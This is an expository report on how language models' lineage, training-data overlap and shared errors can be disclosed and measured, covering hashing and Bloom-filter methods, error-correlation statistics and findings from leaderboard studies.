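Each of these methods requires the training data or the weights. Users of a closed model have neither and can only query it. Closed models' ancestors are therefore the hardest to identify without the developer's disclosure, and developers of closed models are also the least likely to volunteer this information.

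### Ordinary inheritance

Most inheritance occurs because a fine-tuned model starts out with all of its base model's behavior, and further training mainly changes what the new examples target. Suppose a base model refuses all questions about drug doses, and a developer fine-tunes it to summarize clinical notes. The refusals may well survive, because nothing in the new data corrects them. A hospital that later wants to ask about doses wouldn't understand the refusals unless it knew which base model was used. This is the hidden heritage problem that Chae and colleagues describe. Biases can survive for the same reason. Fine-tuning can also weaken a behavior by accident, so the hospital would have to test the model anyway, but knowing the base would help it choose what to test first.

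Distillation passes on visible habits less reliably. The smaller Apertus models shared their teacher's weakness in math, but the student models that Goel and colleagues trained avoided most of their teachers' correctable mistakes.

License terms are different because testing cannot reveal them. A company could test a fine-tune of Kimi K2.5 for a month without learning that the base model's license requires attribution above a certain revenue. Legal conditions can also change after release, as Twitter's did for the posts used to train the pathology model PLIP. Wang and colleagues point out that lawyers and regulators still dispute what such changes mean for derived models. People using a model derived from PLIP would not know that this dispute concerns them unless they knew the model's lineage.

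### Recalling a faulty model

If a model turned out to be faulty, the records that Wang and colleagues propose would make it possible to warn the people responsible for every model descended from it. A carmaker can similarly recall the right cars when it discovers a faulty airbag, because it knows which ones contain the part. With such records, Wang and colleagues could have queried a database for the models that depended on PLIP instead of doing a long search by hand.

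To support a recall, lineage records have to be machine-readable, since a name mentioned only in a technical report would not trigger a warning. They also have to identify the exact version, because a developer may fix a fault in the next release.

The warning would show only that exposure was possible. PLIP's developers used 32,000 images from LAION-5B, a collection of more than five billion. If the 32,000 were a random sample and the collection held a thousand images of child sexual abuse, the expected number in the sample would be less than 0.01. The warning would still have been useful, because PLIP's developers could have checked 32,000 images quickly. The developers of the four medical models that depended on PLIP could not easily have done so.

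The problem is also harder to fix than a faulty airbag. A developer can't replace the base of a finished model, and usually has to repeat the fine-tuning on a corrected one. Some developers will not do this. Wang and colleagues note that Labeled Faces in the Wild, a face dataset with known ethical problems, still had over 3,000 downloads in one month.

Users' demand for lineage information is moderate. Ajibode, Ben Sghaier and colleagues (2026), in *When Model Release Meets Model Reuse*, surveyed 50 people who publish models on Hugging Face and 95 who build software with them. Only 25% of the builders rated disclosure of the base model as critical when choosing a model, compared with 48.8% of the publishers. Just under a third of the builders traced lineage past the immediate parent, mostly because they worried about quality and reliability. Only about 5% of the builders invited took part,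 so these figures are rough. They are still a reason to prefer automatic warnings to longer cards, because a warning reaches people who never look past the immediate parent.

### When a name is informative

A user who knows only the name of a model's base can assume the model has the base's faults until tests show otherwise, especially if it is a compressed copy that has had no further training. She can also look up the license.

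Knowing a model's teacher is much less useful for predicting the model's traits without two more details. The first is whether the teacher and student share a base model. If they do, the student can pick up even traits that have no visible connection to the training data. If they don't, and the student learned only from unrelated text, the evidence so far suggests that hidden traits usually pass weakly or not at all. The second is whether the student learned from the teacher's text or its probabilities, since probabilities can transfer a preference even between unrelated models. There is less evidence about teachers that only graded the student's attempts, although Li and colleagues cite work showing that preference labels can also transfer hidden traits.

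Even with both details, a user would know only roughly what to look for. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (Zhao and Zhong, 2026) gave teachers a favorite color, city or animal and measured how the student's liking for 30 alternatives changed. In 75.3% of cases, another option, usually a similar one, gained more than the teacher's favorite. A teacher whose favorite color was emerald could produce a student that leaned toward green. These were favorable conditions for prediction, because teacher and student always shared a base model.

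Existing disclosures supply these details unevenly. Cursor names Kimi K2.5 as the base of Composer 2.5 but not the model that generated its synthetic tasks. Readers therefore can't tell whether that model was another version of Kimi K2.5, which could pass on hidden traits more easily than an unrelated model could. OpenAI's summary for GPT-6 Astra is more useful on this point because it rules out fine-tuning, so Astra probably does not share weights with the older GPT models that supplied its synthetic data. OpenAI doesn't specify whether Astra was trained on those models' text or their probabilities.

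## Training-data overlap: what it means and whether it can be reported

The measured training-data overlap between two models depends heavily on what counts as the same text. Calculating it requires data from both developers, so neither can do it alone. The evidence that overlap predicts shared mistakes is also weaker than many researchers assume.

### Sources, documents and passages

Two models overlap at the level of sources if their developers drew on the same named collection. GPT-6 Astra and Meta's first LLaMA model, for example, both used Common Crawl. Such overlap is easy to report but not very informative, since developers take different crawls and keep different pages. *SmolLM2* (2025) compares two filtered versions of Common Crawl. FineWeb-Edu keeps pages that a classifier rates as educational, while DCLM has more varied and conversational text. The researchers trained a model on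 350 billion tokens of each. The FineWeb-Edu model scored higher on three tests of academic knowledge and the DCLM model on two tests of common sense, although a card for either could truthfully give its source as Common Crawl.

Measuring overlap at the document level means counting the web pages, articles or books that appear in both corpora, which requires a rule for when two documents are the same. Idahl, Astappiev and colleagues (2026), in *RefinedGAW*, built a corpus from the websites of German academic institutions and compared its German web pages with the German part of FineWeb2, a much larger web corpus. They found that 6% of the pages had a web address that also appeared in FineWeb2, while 11% had a likely near-duplicate there. For PDFs, which they compared with a different corpus, 17% shared an address and 16% had a likely near-duplicate. The two measures can differ because the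 same text can appear at several addresses and the text at one address can change.

Shared web addresses predict shared text better when the corpora are already similar. *The Growing Gains and Pains of Iterative Web Corpora Crawling* (2026) gives a formula that makes this prediction to within 5 percentage points, but it covers only two rounds of crawling by the same project in the same South Slavic languages.

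Passage-level overlap is text shared by documents that otherwise differ, such as a news agency report that hundreds of articles quote. *The Mosaic Memory of Large Language Models* (2024) describes a method that finds every exact repeat of at least 50 tokens. *The Inverse Scaling Effect of Pre-Trained Language Model Surprisal* (2025) measures the longest run of tokens that a test passage shares with a training corpus, and notes that small changes in wording break the match.

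### Why one percentage misleads

Suppose one developer trains on 10 trillion tokens and another on 2 trillion, and the two corpora share 1.5 trillion. The shared text is 75% of the smaller corpus, 15% of the larger, and 14% of the two combined (10.5 trillion tokens, counting the shared text once). All three figures are correct, but a developer who wanted its model to look independent would report the 14%, so a card would have to give the overlap as a percentage of each corpus.

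The unit used to measure overlap can also change which corpora appear most similar. *Mix, MinHash, and Match* (2025) measured how much several Arabic corpora share. FineWeb-2 shared more tokens with CulturaX (6.11 billion) than with HPLT 2.0 (5.62 billion), but more documents with HPLT 2.0 (6.59 million) than with CulturaX (4.58 million).

The choice of what to include also changes the measured overlap. The 11% that Idahl and colleagues found applies to German pages. For their whole web collection, which has many pages in English and other languages, the overlap with the same German corpus is 5%.

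Repeated text also makes overlap harder to measure. *Zyda-2* (2024) reports that about 80% of both DCLM and FineWeb-Edu consisted of internal duplicates, so a count of unique documents could differ greatly from a count of all copies. Developers also repeat good material on purpose. The Pile, an open corpus common in research, contains 825 gibibytes of documents, or 1,254 gibibytes with the extra copies its makers added of some parts. If two models share the repeated parts, they have more training in common than a list of documents would suggest.

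### Comparing data without showing it

Developers treat their training data as a trade secret, but they could measure overlap without sharing it. The simplest way uses a hash function, which turns a text into a short string. The same text always gives the same string, and nobody can turn the string back into the text. Two developers could each hash every document in their training data and compare the lists. Idahl and colleagues used hashes to remove exact copies from their own corpus, which cut it from 786 million web documents to 111 million.

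If a developer publishes hashes of its training documents, anyone who has a text can hash it and check whether it was in the training data. A newspaper could do this for every article it has published. Comparing hashes also misses all near-duplicates, because one extra space produces a completely different hash.

In *Data Portraits*, Marone and Van Durme (2023) developed a more compact record that also works for passages. They cut the Pile into strips of 50 characters and recorded them in a Bloom filter, a long row of bits that all start at 0. Hashing a strip gives a few positions in the row, and the bits there are set to 1. To check a new text, one hashes every 50-character stretch and looks up its positions. If any of those bits is still 0, the stretch is not among the recorded strips. If all of them are 1, it probably is, although about one absent stretch in a thousand also has all its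 bits at 1 by chance.

The filter for the Pile takes up 27 gigabytes, about 3% of the corpus's size. At that rate, a filter for 10 trillion tokens of four characters each would need about 1.2 terabytes, which fits on an ordinary hard drive. A second developer could check its own corpus against the filter and calculate how much of that corpus the first developer had also used. Marone and Van Durme point out that even a company with a closed model could publish such a filter without releasing its text. To reconstruct a document, someone who knew one strip of it would have to guess all 50 characters of the next, but the newspaper could still look up its own articles.

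MinHash can also find near-duplicates. A program lists every run of, say, five words in a document, hashes each run and keeps only the smallest value. It repeats this with 100 different hash functions, which gives a sketch of 100 numbers. If *A* and *B* are the sets of runs in two documents, the chance that a given number matches is

|*A* ∩ *B*| / |*A* ∪ *B*|

or the runs found in both documents divided by the runs found in either. This is because every run in the combined set is equally likely to have the smallest value, and the numbers match only if the run that has it occurs in both documents. If 80 of the 100 numbers match, the documents have about 80% of their runs in common. *SlimPajama-DC* (2023) used 80% as the threshold for removing duplicates from a corpus of over a trillion tokens, which took 64 processor cores and 1.4 terabytes of memory.

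MinHash misses a short document inside a long one. A 300-word abstract makes up about 1% of a 30,000-word thesis, so their similarity score falls far below the threshold even though the thesis contains every word of the abstract. MinHash sketches also reveal more than plain hashes, since a publisher could use them to recognize edited copies of its work.

Private set intersection reveals the least. In one common version, each developer hashes its documents, encrypts the hashes with a secret key and sends them to the other, which encrypts them again with its own key and returns them. The order of encryption makes no difference, so a document that both developers have ends up as the same string, and neither developer can read the rest. If they shuffle the lists before returning them, they learn only how many documents match.

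*Privacy-Preserving Data Deduplication for Enhancing Federated Learning of Language Models* (2024) cites work that scaled private set intersection to a billion items. A corpus of 10 trillion tokens could have ten billion documents, but the developers could compare a sample made up of documents whose hash, written as a decimal number, ends in 000. A shared document has the same hash for both developers, so it enters both samples or neither, and each sample would have only about ten million documents. A dishonest developer could still enter a list of, say, a publisher's novels to find out how many its rival had used, so an outside auditor would have to check that each side entered its real data.

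None of these methods works well when corpora have been cleaned differently. *What's In My Big Data?* (2023) compared open corpora by hashing whole documents. Only half of OpenWebText's unique documents appeared in the Pile, although OpenWebText is one of the Pile's sources. Documents from S2ORC, a collection of academic papers, matched nothing in the other general corpora, some of which probably contain the same papers in a different format. An overlap figure for two commercial developers could therefore depend as much on whether they extracted text with the same software as on whether they used the same pages. Paraphrasing hides even more overlap. If a developer has a model paraphrase a million web pages, the result may share almost no five-word runs with the originals but keep all their factual errors.

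### What dataset documentation can offer

In 2018, before language models trained on trillions of tokens, Gebru and colleagues proposed that every dataset come with a datasheet describing its motivation, composition, intended uses and maintenance, according to Hugging Face's *The Landscape of ML Documentation Tools*. With datasheets for two models' corpora, a reader could at least compare the sources. OpenAI's EU summary for GPT-6 Astra describes training data at the same level of detail.

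This works less well for web-scale corpora, which are too large for anyone to read and often contain one another. According to *What's In My Big Data?*, half of the unique documents in RedPajama, an open copy of the first LLaMA model's training mix, come from C4, an older web corpus. If one card named only RedPajama and another only C4, a reader would see no common source. Marone and Van Durme give the example of OPT, an open model whose datasheet describes its corpus as a filtered union of listed datasets, but whose final corpus nobody can inspect. *Dolma* (2024), which describes an open corpus of three trillion tokens, notes that developers disclose less and less about their pretraining data and how they prepare it.

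Records are poor even for small, curated datasets. The Data Provenance Initiative, a research collective, audited the licensing and attribution of more than 1,800 text datasets in 2023. License information on popular hosting sites was missing for more than 70% of the datasets and often wrong for the rest. A developer who relies on such records may not know where its own data came from.

Overlap also has to be reported for each pair of models, a problem datasheets don't have. Fifty models form 1,225 pairs, and a fifty-first would add 50 more. It would be simpler for every developer to report how much of a few well-known public corpora it used. If two developers each used 70% of the same corpus, a reader can work out that they share at least 40% of it, without either developer contacting the other.

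### Does shared data cause shared errors?

In *Picking on the Same Person*, Bommasani, Creel and colleagues (2022) proposed the component-sharing hypothesis, which is that if decision-makers build their systems from the same data or models, those systems will more often fail the same people. They measured this by dividing the rate at which all systems fail a person by the rate expected if the systems failed independently. A ratio above 1 means that the systems fail the same people more often than expected by chance.

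To test the effect of sharing training data, researchers trained simple models to predict different things about people, such as whether they have a job or health insurance. In one setup, all the models trained on the same people's records, and in the other, each model trained on different people from the same population. Accuracy was nearly identical, but models with shared records were generally wrong about the same people more often. There were exceptions, and the gap closed as the training sets grew.

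With enough data, models trained on separate samples of the same population learn much the same thing. This matters most for language models. If it also holds for text, two developers could train on entirely different web pages and get models with similar faults, even though their overlap figure would be zero.

The researchers also tested models built on a shared pretrained model, with mixed results. Models trained from scratch on celebrity photographs failed together more often than models built on CLIP, which was pretrained on a much larger and broader collection. The researchers suggest that the broader data kept the CLIP-based models from picking up quirks of the celebrity photographs. If so, sharing a narrow dataset can lead to more shared failures than sharing a broadly pretrained model.

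In *Ecosystem-level Analysis of Deployed Machine Learning Reveals Homogeneous Outcomes*, Toups and colleagues (2023) found the expected pattern in commercial systems, which failed together more often than chance would predict. They could not test whether shared components were the cause, because they knew little about how the companies had built the systems. Another possible cause is that some examples are hard for everyone. In a set of skin images, two dermatologists' diagnoses coincided even more than two models' did, relative to chance.

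*Exploring Causes of Representational Similarity in Machine Learning Models* (Li, Vu and colleagues, 2025) varied overlap most directly. The researchers trained pairs of models with the same architecture and amount of data, and increased the proportion of data each pair shared from none to all. The models' internal representations generally became steadily more alike, including in small language models trained on Shakespeare or children's stories. In a separate experiment with image models, representations also became more alike when the images stayed the same and only the tasks were made more similar. The researchers did not measure errors, however, and two models can represent a question similarly but answer it differently.

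Two other experiments suggest that other factors matter more than shared data. Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025), in *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, swapped the fine-tuning data of two pretrained models and tested the resulting models for 32 cognitive biases, such as judging a treatment differently when told its survival rate instead of its death rate. Models with the same base had more similar biases than models with the same fine-tuning data. The two bases differed in both architecture and pretraining data, so the experiment cannot separate their effects.

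In *Quantifying Correlations of Machine Learning Models*, Li, Sarna and Lin (2025) trained several kinds of image classifier on the same pictures. The convolutional networks made similar errors, but these were only weakly correlated with the errors of the other classifiers. The paper lists shared datasets among the causes of correlated errors, but it does not compare these models with ones trained on different data.

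Two models trained on the same data can still make many different errors. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) compared two models trained to judge other models' answers. They had the same base model and training, and differed only in random seed. Their error correlation was 0.36 to 0.39, on a scale where 0 means no correlation and 1 means they always fail together. The average correlation between different models was 0.24. The comparison covers only one pair of small models, but it suggests that training-data overlap can matter less than one might expect.

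Shared data could cause shared errors by leaving models with the same gaps in their knowledge. If so, a model that misses one question should tend to miss others that depend on the same fact. Ali (2026), in *Where Cross-Question Structure in LLM Errors Comes From*, looked for such clusters of errors across 24 models. Beyond differences in overall skill, the strongest pattern was a preference for certain answer letters, which came mostly from one small Llama model. The clustering that remained after correcting for guessing was barely significant.

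Many papers offer shared data as an explanation for similar behavior between models without testing it. Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, found an error correlation of 0.77 among three companies' models on 568 forecasting questions, and lists training-data overlap as one of three possible causes. *The Digital Afterlife of Empires* (2026) argues that four models have the same misconceptions about writing systems because web text is the only thing they have in common. But the models may also have similar architectures, and may have trained on text from one another's chatbots. *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026) cites Bommasani and colleagues as support for the hypothesis that shared data and shared models both lead to similar behavior, although their results for shared models were mixed.

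The decisive experiment would pretrain the same architecture on corpora with different amounts of overlap, repeat each run with several random seeds, and compare which questions the models get wrong. Itzhak and colleagues considered pretraining one model on different corpora but rejected the idea as too expensive. *The Lexical Imprint of Pre-training Data* (2026) describes an experiment close to this one, in which models of the same size were trained on different corpora. The largest scored 73.7% on a science test after training on FineWeb-Edu and 70.2% after training on DCLM. The paper reports only total scores, but comparing the models' answers to each question would show whether they missed the same ones.

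### What an overlap figure would add

Training-data overlap adds very little for someone choosing models to combine once they have measured how correlated the models' errors are. Suppose a hospital wants a second model to check the first one's summaries. One candidate shares 75% of its training data with the first model, but their error correlation on the hospital's own test cases is 0.1. Another shares only 15% but has an error correlation of 0.4. If both candidates are equally accurate, the hospital should choose the first candidate, because overlap is only indirect evidence of shared errors, which the hospital has measured directly.

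Lineage is also a better explanation than overlap when two models are almost identical. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) found that a Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same wrong answer on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, compared with an average of about 60% for all pairs in the dataset. The researchers knew of no public link between the two models. Many of the other pairs presumably also shared a lot of web text, so a shared ancestor is a more likely explanation than shared web pages.

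Overlap could matter for rare errors that no test covers, such as a wrong dose in a table that both models learned from. A percentage would not help, because the table could be in the shared text even if the overlap is 1%, or outside it even if the overlap is 75%. A published fingerprint of each corpus, such as a Bloom filter, would be more useful, because anyone who found the faulty table could check which models had trained on it.

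Researchers have a stronger claim to the information than users do. Toups and colleagues could not test the hypothesis on commercial systems because they did not know what went into them. *A Later Test Set Is Not a New Domain* (2026) had the same problem with forecasting models. It found a weak link between a model's training data and where the model performed well, and concluded that settling the question would require disclosure that most published corpora lack.

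A card should therefore name the datasets a developer used, with their versions, and leave out the percentage of overlap with other models. Names matter most for the small, specialized datasets used in fine-tuning, because a single faulty one can make up most of what a model learns about a subject. PLIP's developers had named LAION-5B as a source, and that was enough for people to see that the model might have a problem, without an overlap figure.

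## Behavioral overlap: how shared errors are measured and how common they are

Anyone who can query two models can measure how often they make the same mistakes by asking both a set of questions with known answers and comparing their errors. This doesn't require access to their weights or training data. Researchers who have done this find that most pairs of models, including pairs from different companies, share far more errors than chance would produce. They disagree about how much of this overlap comes from a connection between the models and how much comes from some questions being hard.

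### One set of answers, several measures

Suppose two models answer the same 1,000 four-option questions, and each gets 100 wrong. If their errors were independent, each model would miss 10% of the questions that the other missed, so both would be wrong on 10. Suppose they are instead both wrong on 50 and choose the same wrong option on 40 of those. That leaves 850 questions that both get right and 100 that only one gets right.

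Raw agreement is the share of questions that two models either both get right or both get wrong. If they are both right on 850 of 1,000 questions and both wrong on 50, their raw agreement is 90%. But two independent models with 90% accuracy would agree on 82% of questions, because they would both be right on 81% and both wrong on 1%. At 50% accuracy, they would agree on only 50%. Raw agreement therefore makes accurate models look alike even if their errors are independent.

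Error consistency removes this effect by dividing the agreement above the expected level by the most that was possible:

(0.90 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) = 0.44

Error consistency is 0 for independent models and 1 for models that are wrong on exactly the same questions. A negative score means two models fail together less often than independent models would. When two models are equally accurate, error consistency equals the Pearson correlation between their errors, which is what most papers report as error correlation.

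Both figures would stay the same if the models had chosen different wrong options on all 50 questions that both missed. Agreement when both are wrong measures how often they chose the same wrong option. Here it is 40 out of 50, or 80%, compared with a third if the models had picked among the three wrong options at random. But this measure ignores how often the models fail together. Two models that were both wrong on only five questions, and chose the same option on four, would also score 80%. Dividing the 40 matching errors by the 150 questions that at least one model missed gives 27%, which reflects both how often the models fail together and whether they choose the same wrong answer.

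Goel and colleagues designed a measure called CAPA, for chance-adjusted probabilistic agreement, that also uses the models' probabilities. It has the same form as error consistency:

CAPA = (*A* − *E*) / (1 − *E*)

*A* is the observed agreement. For each question, one multiplies the probabilities that the two models give to the same option, adds up the products over all the options, and then averages over the questions:

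*A* = average of [*p*₁(option 1) × *p*₂(option 1) + *p*₁(option 2) × *p*₂(option 2) + …]

This is how often the models would give the same answer if each drew its answer at random according to its own probabilities. *E* is the agreement expected from independent models. If *a*₁ and *a*₂ are the average probabilities that the two models give to the correct option, and every question has *m* options, then

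*E* = *a*₁*a*₂ + (1 − *a*₁)(1 − *a*₂) / (*m* − 1)

If only the answers are available, one can give each chosen option a probability of 1. In the example, the models give the same answer on 890 questions, so *A* is 0.89, *E* is 0.81 + 0.01/3, and CAPA is 0.41.

The probabilities matter most when a model is nearly undecided. If one model gives two options 51% and 49%, and another gives them 49% and 51%, a comparison of answers would count this as complete disagreement, although the models are almost identical. If one model gives the first option 99% and another gives it 51%, the comparison would count this as complete agreement, although the second model nearly chose the other option. CAPA gives both pairs an observed agreement of about 0.5. The drawback is that two identical models that always split evenly between two options get a CAPA of 0, because their randomly drawn answers would match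 only by chance.

### Hundreds of models on two leaderboards

Kim and colleagues calculated how often each pair of models on two public leaderboards chose the same answer when both were wrong. Hugging Face's Open LLM Leaderboard covers models with published weights, and most of its questions have ten options. Stanford's HELM also covers closed models, and its questions have four options. The last three rows of the table come from a regression, which estimates how many percentage points each feature adds when the others stay the same.

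| | Hugging Face | HELM |
|---|---|---|
| Models | 349 | 71 |
| Questions | 12,032 | 14,042 |
| Average agreement when both models are wrong | 42.3% | 60% |
| Agreement if wrong answers were random | 12.7% | 33.3% |
| Pairs above the random level | 100% | 97.5% |
| Added if both models come from the same company | 6.6 points | 2.2 points |
| Added if both have the same base architecture | 7.6 points | no data |
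| Added if both are one standard deviation more accurate than average | 5.0 points | 13.6 points |

On HELM, accuracy mattered about six times as much as having the same developer. On the Hugging Face leaderboard, sharing both a company and an architecture added 14.2 points, almost three times as much as accuracy. One likely reason is that that leaderboard includes many fine-tunes of the same few models, so lineage can explain more of the variation there. The regression could not include lineage, and architecture is only a rough proxy for it, since two developers can train the same architecture from different starting weights. The recorded features together explained 34% of the variation between pairs on Hugging Face and 61% on HELM.

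Agreement on wrong answers can also easily exceed the random level because test writers deliberately include tempting wrong options, and even unrelated models will often choose the same one. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the models that missed a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that their measure treats all wrong answers as equally attractive.

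The researchers also had 20 models rate how well résumés fitted job descriptions, a task that isn't multiple choice. They measured the models' errors against their own ratings, and the errors correlated at about 0.65 for a typical pair of models from different companies. The correlation was not clearly different for models from the same company.

The most striking pair on HELM was Google's text-unicorn@001 and Writer's palmyra-x-v3, which have no known public link but gave the same wrong answer on 99.87% of the questions both got wrong. There were roughly 3,100 such questions, about 22% of the total, so the two models chose different wrong answers on about four. Two Llama models whose relationship Meta has made public agreed on 97% of their shared errors, which would leave about 90 differences in a set that size.

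A match this close could mean that the two names refer to nearly identical weights, or that the leaderboard recorded one model's answers under both names. Distillation alone is less likely, because a student model usually differs more from its teacher. The answers aren't enough to determine which explanation is right, but the match is a good reason for anyone who uses both models to ask Writer and Google about it.

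### More accurate models share more errors

Goel and colleagues compared 130 models using CAPA and found the same link between accuracy and shared errors. The link held within individual subject categories of both test sets and was stronger among models fine-tuned to follow instructions. Changing the architecture may not be enough to avoid this link, judging by a few models built on Mamba, an alternative to the transformer design that most language models use.

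Newer models show a similar pattern when they judge which of two answers is better. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* reports that on the RewardBench test, a group of GPT, Claude and Grok models was more accurate than a group of models with published weights, and its average error correlation was 0.36 higher. On a second test, about safety, the GPT, Claude and Grok models lost most of their accuracy advantage, but their error correlation was still 0.29 higher, so accuracy can't be the whole explanation. Google's Gemini models had an error correlation of 0.32 on the safety test, close to the 0.29 for the models with published weights.

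By contrast, *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026) reports more similarity among weaker models. Across 62 tasks, the weaker models' scores rose and fell together, with an average correlation of 0.90, while the stronger models' results were more uneven from task to task. On the five tasks that separated the models most, the stronger ones avoided most of the deviation the weaker ones shared. Better models may therefore avoid some shared weaknesses even if their remaining errors are more alike. That would be compatible with the leaderboard results, which count only the remaining errors.

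### Newer models and open-ended questions

The models on the two leaderboards are now old, and multiple-choice questions are a poor match for how people use language models. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, tested 15 models available in mid-2026, including Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.46 on a mix of four fairly easy tests and 0.38 on the harder MMLU-Pro. With larger and partly different sets of models, the average was 0.53 on competition mathematics, 0.27 on programming and 0.25 on graduate-level science.

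Chen also measured how closely a model's errors match when it answers the same questions several times. For the most accurate model, the correlation was 0.80. Among six different models with similar accuracy, it was 0.42. Errors from different models were therefore considerably less alike, but still far from independent.

Question format also affects how many shared errors a test finds. Chen asked models 79 science questions with and without answer options. With the options, each question was answered correctly by at least one model. Without them, every model missed the same 10 questions, and average accuracy fell from 66% to 51%. Guessing among the options can also hide shared ignorance. If fifty models know nothing about a question and each guesses among four options, the chance that all fifty miss it is less than one in a million.

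Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026), in *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models*, asked 15 small and mid-sized models with published weights 529 questions that call for a rough numerical estimate, such as how much water a city uses in a day. They asked each question hundreds of times and measured errors in orders of magnitude. All 15 models tended to overestimate small quantities and underestimate large ones. After the researchers removed that common tendency, different models' average errors still correlated at 0.60 to 0.69, depending on the method, so if one model's estimate for a question was much too high, another's usually was too.

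Some of the highest error correlations come from forecasting. Spiro asked GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro for the probability that each of 568 events would happen, and calculated each error as the probability minus the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if not). The errors correlated at 0.82 between GPT-4o and Claude, 0.75 between GPT-4o and Gemini, and 0.74 between Claude and Gemini. Some questions had been resolved before the models were trained, so the models might have known the answers. When Spiro removed the 27% of questions on which all three were correct and extremely confident, the average correlation rose only from 0.77 to 0.78.

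Spiro contrasts this with correlations of 0.1 to 0.3 between human forecasters, but that range comes from earlier research on other questions. The calculation also raises the models' correlation, because both errors are measured against the same outcome. Suppose 30% of the events happen, and two forecasters who know nothing about the individual events each guess about 30%, varying independently by about 10 percentage points. Both guesses are far too low when an event happens and too high when it doesn't, so their errors correlate at 0.95, even though the forecasters share only a sensible average guess. The result shows that the three models missed the same surprises, but it is weak evidence that they share a particular bias.

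### Similar text is not the same as shared errors

Researchers can measure how similar two models' responses are even when a request has no correct answer, such as a request for a joke or a product name. *Artificial Hivemind* (2025) collected 50 responses from each model to each of 100 open-ended prompts. It then used an embedding model to turn each response into a list of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings got similar lists, and compared the lists.

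The score is hard to interpret alone, since any two answers to the same prompt will have something in common. *The Multilingual Artificial Hivemind* (2026) provides a comparison with people, using 390 prompts in 13 languages, each also answered by about three people. *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), which covers 18 models, notes that the same score can mean different things under different embedding models. Two developers who reported text similarity on their cards would therefore have to use the same embedding model for their scores to be comparable.

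Text similarity also seems to be a poor guide to shared errors. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, collected open-ended responses from 38 models, including GPT-5.6, and separately tested the same models on ten sets of questions with known answers. For each pair of models, they counted matching wrong answers as a share of the cases in which at least one of the two was wrong. To account for wrong options that attract many models, they estimated how often the other 36 models chose the same wrong answer as one another. On the resulting scale, where 0 is chance, the pairs whose responses were most similar in meaning averaged 0.141 and the least similar pairs averaged 0.139.

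Tieman and Markou compared the same responses using text compression, which worked better. A compression program can store two texts together in less space than it needs to store them separately if they share many sequences of characters. They used this saving to measure the distance between models, after correcting for how often each character occurred. The closest pairs averaged 0.167 on the shared-error scale and the most distant 0.086. The link between distance and shared errors held in all ten sets of questions but was modest, with an average rank correlation of −0.22 after allowing for accuracy and similarity of meaning. Even the most distant pairs shared more errors than expected by chance, so measuring text distance cannot replace testing for shared errors directly.

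### Hard questions

Two models can fail together just because some questions are harder than others. Suppose 200 of the 1,000 questions in the first example are hard and the rest are easy. Both models get every easy question right and miss each hard one with 50% probability, independently of each other. Each is then wrong on 100 questions, and both are wrong on 50, a quarter of the hard ones. Error consistency is 0.44 over the whole test, as before, but 0 among the hard questions alone.

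In *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026) tested how much this matters on the same two leaderboards that Kim and colleagues had used. They predicted each answer from the model's overall ability and then measured the remaining correlation. When they also accounted for each question's difficulty, most of the remaining correlations shrank sharply, and some became slightly negative. Goel and colleagues had used a simpler check for difficulty, comparing easier and harder questions, and found only slightly more similarity on the harder ones.

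But the estimates of difficulty came from the models' own answers. If every model in a sample has the same blind spot, the questions it affects look hard. A person can easily count the letters in a long made-up word, but a comparison limited to language models might rate the task as very difficult. When Jo and colleagues analyzed OpenAI's models alone, the models' errors looked unrelated. The correlation among them reappeared as models from other companies were added. Jo and colleagues also proved that a sufficiently flexible baseline can explain away any correlation.

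The HELM models were too similar to distinguish between these explanations. The Hugging Face models were more varied and formed two clusters, which lined up with the models' origins, including their family and contributors, but not with accuracy or subject. This is some of the better evidence that common origins influence models' errors, because overall ability and difficulty don't explain the clusters.

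The 50 shared errors are equally harmful to someone who relies on both models, whatever the cause, but the cause affects what she can do about them. If the questions are hard for every model, replacing one of the two won't help much, but if both models inherited the errors from a common ancestor, replacing one with an unrelated model might.

### Answer keys, prompts and versions

Mistakes in the answer key can also be counted as shared errors. Suppose the key is wrong for 20 of the 1,000 questions, and both models answer those questions correctly. The test records 20 shared errors with matching answers. Without those questions, each model is wrong on 30 questions instead of 50, and error consistency falls from 0.44 to 0.32. As models improve, they make fewer mistakes of their own, while the mistakes in the key remain. Two perfect models would be marked wrong only where the key is wrong, and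 their answers would match every time. Mistakes in the key could therefore produce part of the trend toward more similar errors among better models.

In the test of numerical estimates, the models' own mistakes were a bigger problem than faulty answer keys. Fortuna and Bertalanič flagged 5.5% of the answers in the key as possibly wrong, and removing them changed the models' average error per question by only 5.3%. The models were off by a factor of more than 100 on 30% to 63% of the questions. Key errors would matter more for a model that gets 95% of a test right.

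Accurate models also leave fewer errors to compare. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) tests whether GPT-4.1 and each of three Claude models choose the same wrong option more often than their individual preferences among the options would predict. GPT-4.1 clearly did so with Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. GPT-4.1 and the stronger Claude Opus 4.7 were both wrong on only 12 questions. They chose the same option on six of these, or 50%, compared with an expected 27%, but with so few cases the difference could be due to chance.

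How researchers run a test can also create correlations. Ali found that one model's errors on different questions were unrelated when it answered each question independently, but became related when all the questions in a run shared a random seed or worked examples in the prompt. Fortuna and Bertalanič used two versions of their prompt, and for one Qwen model, answers from the same run deviated from the model's usual error in similar ways, with a correlation of 0.65. Almost all of that correlation disappeared when they compared each answer with the average for its own run.

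Grading can have a similar effect. Chen's first program for extracting answers looked for the first letter of the response and often misread the answers of models that gave long explanations. It got Llama 4 Maverick's accuracy wrong by 26 percentage points. If two models write long explanations, such a program can mark both wrong on questions they answered correctly.

The same answers can give different error correlations depending on the statistic used. On the mathematics questions, Chen obtained 0.53 with the ordinary correlation and 0.78 with the tetrachoric correlation, which assumes that each right or wrong answer reflects a continuous underlying tendency. A model card that gave an error correlation without naming the statistic would therefore be hard to compare with any other.

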